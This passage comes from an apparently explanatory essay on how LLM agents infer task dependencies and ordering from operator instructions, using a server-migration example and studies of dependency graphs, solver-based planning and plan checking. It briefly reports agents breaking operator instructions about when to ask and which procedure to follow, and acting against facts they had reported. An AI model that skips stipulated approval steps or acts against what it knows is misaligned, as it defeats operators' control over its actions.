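In this example, asking need not delay anything. The agent can send the question and start the copy at the same time. The help page takes 40 minutes and the other steps take 75, so if the answer arrives within 35 minutes, everything can finish by minute 75. If it arrives at minute 60, the work can finish at minute 100, which is 15 minutes sooner than doing all the steps one after another. If the rule covers only changes to the page, the agent could also prepare the new screenshots while it waits, leaving the page unchanged.

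Asking is worth more when the same procedure will run many times, because one answer covers every run. If the rule exists and the agent guesses wrong, it will break the rule each time.

The weak point of this calculation is p. An agent can raise its estimate of p when the operator writes "only after" or "once approved", or when a step involves payment, deletion or publication. But it would have to be very confident to put p below 2% from the wording alone, and no study above tests whether agents can estimate p that well.

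The calculation also assumes that the given order works. If an operator lists the notice about the switch before the switch, an agent that follows the list would tell customers something false, so keeping to the given order is not the cautious choice. The agent should make the switch first if the rest of the text makes the dependency clear, and otherwise ask.

Agents do not reliably ask when they should. In the multi-turn tasks of *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for delegating work to agents, 29.5% of attempts ended after a single agent turn without a reply from the user, although some of these attempts succeeded. The instructions that models broke most often included those about when to ask and which procedure to follow. GPT-6 Astra, however, broke only 1.1% of the instructions about asking and making assumptions. Asking too much also annoys users, and *Babysitting AI Agents* includes both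 asking too much and asking too little among agents' failures.

### Guidance from AI developers

Some of the developers' published guidance covers which source an agent should follow when two conflict. As Xu and Wu note, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. This helps an agent decide between an operator and a web page, but not with the server move, where the same operator gives the steps and their order in one sentence.

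The software around a model can push it towards a literal reading. Claude Code introduces instruction files by telling the model "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex adds no such sentence, but Xu and Wu found that it followed the outdated files in 93.9% of its choices, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code. The wording is therefore evidently not the main cause of the behaviour they observed.

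Other guidance is about changing what operators write. Claude Code's documentation tells users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated lines. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes advice to developers, apparently from Anthropic, that instructions written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable and should be removed if the model does better without them. Breunig gives what sounds like the opposite advice, that operators must specify anything that differs from the model's default behavior.

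The two pieces of advice are compatible if operators delete only sequences that the model would work out for itself, while keeping any stipulated order and marking it as a rule. Deleting an approval step because the agent works faster without it would remove the agent's only information about the rule.

Xu and Wu also suggest that developers train models to check descriptions of code against the code itself. That would help with an outdated convention, and perhaps with an order that once reflected a technical dependency, but not with an approval rule, because the code doesn't show whether the manager still has to approve.

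## Writing the dependencies down before planning

An agent that plans straight from an operator's message has to work out the dependencies and choose the next action at the same time, and the order of the sentences can affect both. Alternatively, the model can first write out the dependency graph for a person or program to check. The checked graph then determines which steps can start.

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from models that write schedules, usually from texts that state every dependency outright. No study below changed the narrated order of a task to test whether a graph keeps models from being misled by it, so the evidence for that benefit is indirect.

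### The procedure on the server move

In the backward version of the operator's message, the notice comes first, then the switch, the copy and the help page. The model lists the steps and writes down what each one needs before it can start and what it produces.

| Step | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| N: notify customers | The time of the switch | Informed customers |
| S: switch traffic | A new server that holds the data | Traffic on the new server, the time of the switch |
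| C: copy the data | Nothing from the other steps | A new server that holds the data |
| H: refresh the help page | Nothing from the other steps | Current screenshots |

It then draws an arrow only where one step produces something another step needs. This gives C→S and S→N, and leaves H without an arrow. If the entries are right, the order of the rows makes no difference.

This matching cannot find an order that the operator has stipulated. Suppose the operator adds, "Leave the help page alone until the notice has gone out." H still needs nothing that N produces, so the model has to record N→H in a separate list, together with the operator's words. If the plan changes, the agent can drop an ordinary arrow when it finds that the later step works without the earlier one, but it can drop an arrow from the separate list only if the operator lifts the requirement.

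A simple program can check that every step appears once and that every need is either met at the start or produced by some step. To find loops, it repeatedly crosses out any step whose prerequisites are all crossed out. If some steps can never be crossed out, the graph contains a loop.

The program then starts every step whose needs are met. Wei (2026) calls these steps the ready set in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*. C and H are ready immediately, S when the copy ends, and N when the switch ends, which gives the 75-minute plan. Under the operator's rule, H has to wait for N, and the work takes 115 minutes.

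In an ordinary agent loop, the model picks one action at a time and the dependencies exist only in its prompt. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 worked this way. Wei proposes a graph-driven design but reports no experiments with it. Its benefits, Wei notes, depend on the planner finding the independent steps.

### Plan Like a Graph

An early large test of the idea used AsyncHow, a benchmark of about 1,600 everyday tasks that Lin and colleagues published in 2024. Each task lists steps with durations and ordering rules such as "Step 1 must precede step 2", and asks for the shortest time in which all the steps can be finished. GPT-4 answered 13% of the questions correctly without help and 66% after seeing three worked examples with the reasoning written out.

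"Plan Like a Graph" prompting adds graphs to the worked examples. For the new task, the model either receives a graph or writes its own. GPT-4 scored 73% with a supplied graph and 78% with its own. The task text already stated every dependency, so the graph helped without adding any facts. But three weaker models, including LLaMA-2-70B, did slightly worse when they wrote their own graphs than with the best ordinary prompt. GPT-4's accuracy still dropped sharply on tasks with many steps and dependencies.

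GPT-4 scored higher with its own graph than with a correct one supplied in the prompt, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. Lin and colleagues suggest that the supplied graph was easy to ignore because it sat in the middle of the prompt, while GPT-4's own graph came just before the answer. They did not test this by moving the supplied graph.

### Leaving the calculation to a solver

Models no longer need much help with short tasks of this kind. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 35B on 320 AsyncHow tasks. When planning directly, the models found the right makespan for 94.4% of the tasks on average.

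The researchers therefore built 600 larger tasks. They generated a random dependency graph for each task, then had a model name the steps and assign their durations while copying the ordering rules word for word. They compared direct planning with auto-formalization, in which the model translates the task into a formal description and a separate program solves it. They used CP-SAT, a constraint solver that searches for start times that satisfy every rule. A plan counted as correct only if both its structure and its makespan were right.

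| Actions in the task | Direct plan correct | Solver's plan correct | Direct plan missing or malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 93% | 0% |
| 20 | 70% | 99% | 8% |
| 50 | 19% | 97% | 47% |
| 100 | 5% | 83% | 77% |

The fall from 96% to 5% does not prove that models should write down the graph, because the prompt for direct planning also told the model to list every dependency. When models formalized the problem, the solver took over the calculation. Many of the direct plans also failed because the model did not produce a complete answer in the required format. The formalizing models could rewrite a faulty description up to three times, and the paper mentions no retries for direct planning, so the rewrites may account for part of the gap.

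The averages also hide large differences between models. With the solver, three of the four models got between 94% and 100% of the 100-action tasks right, but GPT-5-mini got 41%.

Over 99% of the dependencies the models wrote for CP-SAT were real, and the models found over 99% of the real ones. The numbered lists were often misleading, since a rule might require step 3 to come before step 1. Models can evidently ignore the listed order when the text states every dependency and the prompt forbids adding others, as this one did.

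A second set of 140 tasks took place in a simulated kitchen with limited equipment. Direct planning succeeded on 39.8% of them and the solver on 98.8%. In one direct plan, Gemini 3 Flash started frying a potato while a fish occupied the only fryer. The potato does not depend on the fish, because either could go first. The CP-SAT descriptions treated the fryer's capacity as a separate rule, which prevents the overlap without adding a false dependency.

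### One reversed arrow

Zhang and colleagues also had the models write descriptions in PDDL2.1, an established planning language. PDDL has no direct way to write a dependency arrow, so the model has to name a condition that the earlier step brings about and the later step requires. From these descriptions, a program called OPTIC produced correct plans for 13% of the five-action tasks and none of the 100-action ones.

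One failure came from a recipe for farina, a wheat porridge. Under the rules, step 3, whisking the grains, had to precede step 1, measuring them. GPT-5-mini wrote this dependency correctly, then added the reverse. Neither step could start before the other finished, so OPTIC returned no plan.

The added arrow matches the list's numbering. It also matches common sense, because a cook would normally measure grains before whisking them. One example is not enough to tell which of these caused the error, or whether the model just reversed the direction.

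A loop is at least easy to detect. If the model had written only the reversed arrow in the server move, N→S instead of S→N, there would have been no loop, and the solver would have returned a plan without reporting an error. That plan would send the notice at minute 0, start the copy and the help page at the same time, and finish the switch at minute 70. Its makespan is five minutes shorter than the correct plan's, so the error looks like an improvement.

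### Letting a fixed program build the graph

PDDL's poor results are also a reason to be careful with the needs-and-produces table, which resembles a PDDL description. The table is useful for finding arrows, but the model should not also have to keep a large set of formal conditions consistent.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which the model wrote a plain list of actions, durations and arrows, and a fixed program turned the list into PDDL. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. For CP-SAT, a similar list raised accuracy from 83.4% to 92.8%, but this gain is doubtful because nearly all of it came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That model scored 48% without the list in this test, but at least 94% at every task size in the main experiment. CP-SAT solved every task when it was given the true graph.

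A system from Microsoft applies the same division to call centres. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) start from a rule written by an administrator, such as one that raises a waiting customer's priority every ten seconds and ends the conversation after three minutes. A model selects the relevant actions and conditions and writes a compact summary of the rule. A fixed program then expands the summary into the full graph.

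The tests of the system used 635 synthetic rules, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results. For GPT-5.3-chat, the share of valid workflows rose from 56.4% with one large prompt to 80.6% with the system. Claude Opus 4.6, judging its own output, improved from 84.1% to 88.8%, and GPT-4.1 got slightly worse. The system's output was in a valid format almost every time, and it used just over half as many tokens as the large prompt.

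But a workflow in a valid format can still have wrong arrows. Ordering errors, mainly arrows in the wrong direction, appeared in 49.5% of the failures across all versions tested. The full system reduced them from 12.5 to 9.1 per 100 rules, while cutting incomplete rules by more than half. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search of the judge's explanations. The tests were also offline, and on the actual platform a person reviews each workflow before it goes live.

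### When the graph is only advice

A model can ignore a graph in its prompt, and in the backward-story tests the graph stopped helping when the prompt included the story again alongside it. An agent may also report the relevant facts correctly and then act in ways that contradict them.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated what information the model had by analysing its internal activity and by questioning it separately. This information was often more reliable than the model's moves. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway.

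They also estimated how much worse each move was than the best one available given the model's information. This gap shrank by about 43% after the model reasoned. The estimate is rough because the value model used to make it correctly predicted only 45% of the moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

Another experiment added one sentence to the model's reasoning, stating that its second choice was correct. The model always switched when it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and switched in 62.5% of cases when it had been at least 95% sure. A graph written during reasoning could therefore strongly influence an agent, but so could a later remark that contradicts it. The study tested one fairly small model in one maze and used no dependency graphs, so applying its results to planning is an inference.

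It is safer for the software to enforce the dependency graph. In the server move, the model would still write the notice, but the software would not send it until the switch had finished. The software also needs to enforce stipulated orders in this way.

Tests of agents that act step by step also favour planning first. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 tasks with hidden formal rules. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan in advance, and no setup solved more than 40% when acting through tools. Acting was no harder in principle, because an agent could fetch the task description, write the whole plan and then carry it out. But agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions were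 not met. The plans were sequences, so this is evidence for planning in advance but not for using graphs.

### Dependencies the text never states

The solver experiments rewarded models for copying the stated rules, but ordinary instructions leave many dependencies out. For example, the rules for one of the cake recipes that Zhang and colleagues used never say that the oven must be hot or the pans greased before baking. GPT-5-mini added both requirements in its PDDL description and got a makespan of 62 minutes instead of the official 53. The paper counts the added dependencies as false, but a cook might well prefer the model's version, because the 53-minute plan starts the mixing and baking step at minute 8, when the oven still needs seven minutes to heat up.

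Models often leave out requirements when they have to supply them themselves. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 plans without errors. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained latent failures, which don't halt the plan when they occur but spoil the result. In the paper's example, a robot cuts raw chicken and then uses the unwashed board for salad, so every action succeeds but the salad is unsafe.

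The needs-and-produces table doesn't show this problem unless it also records what each step spoils. The server graph may have a similar gap. If customers keep placing orders on the old server after the copy ends, the sequence C, H, S, N leaves 40 minutes of orders on that server, even though it is valid under the graph. The operator would need to block new orders before the copy or require the switch to come immediately after it.

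Prompting a strong model to check its plans for such gaps can help. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its drafts against a checklist that included food safety and missing steps, the share of its plans with latent failures fell from 56% to 14%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share fell only from 52% to 46%.

A formal check can also reveal a missing action. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a task that a conventional planner correctly reported as impossible. A language model found that the microwave had to be on and that no available action turned it on, then added one that did.

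### Checking a graph that looks finished

In a dependency graph, an arrow the model guessed looks the same as one the operator specified. The solver's output can make the two even harder to tell apart. GPT-5-mini's CP-SAT plans for 100-action tasks had the right makespan, or finishing time, in 86% of cases but were fully correct in only 41%, so checking the makespan alone would have missed many errors. It helps to store a reason with every arrow, either the need it meets or the operator's words, and to mark the arrows the model inferred.

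*Multi-Agent Procedural Graph Extraction with Structural and Logical Refinement* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated some of this checking. Its system simulates many routes through an extracted graph to find dead ends. It also turns parts of the graph back into prose and compares that prose with the source text. With GPT-4o, the F1 score for sequence arrows rose from 0.43 to 0.48, but asking the model to revise its own graph raised it nearly as much. An arrow counted only if the steps at both ends also matched the reference, so the low scores partly reflect errors in identifying the steps. Simulating routes is unlikely to expose a spurious dependency that only delays a step.

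To check whether the narrated order influenced the arrows, the model could derive them twice, with the steps listed in a different order each time, and ask the operator about any arrow that changes. None of these studies tried this, and it would miss any error the model makes both times.

### The cost for simple tasks

A graph is not worth the effort for every request. On five-action tasks, direct planning was slightly more accurate than the solver. Ying and colleagues' checked graphs used about 2,500 tokens each, compared with 305 for a single attempt without examples. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, heavier prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt, with no clear gain.

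Keeping a graph up to date also takes care. When Zhang and colleagues changed the kitchen tasks partway through, rewriting the whole description after each change gave correct plans in only 46.1% of cases. This rose to 84.5% when the model described only what had changed and the program kept track of finished and running steps.

Writing the dependencies down as a graph is most useful when a task has long independent steps, or steps that an agent cannot undo, such as sending a notice. Even if an agent does one thing at a time, the graph would keep it from sending the notice too early. The graph would add nothing for "copy the data, then switch traffic", because the sentence already states the only dependency.
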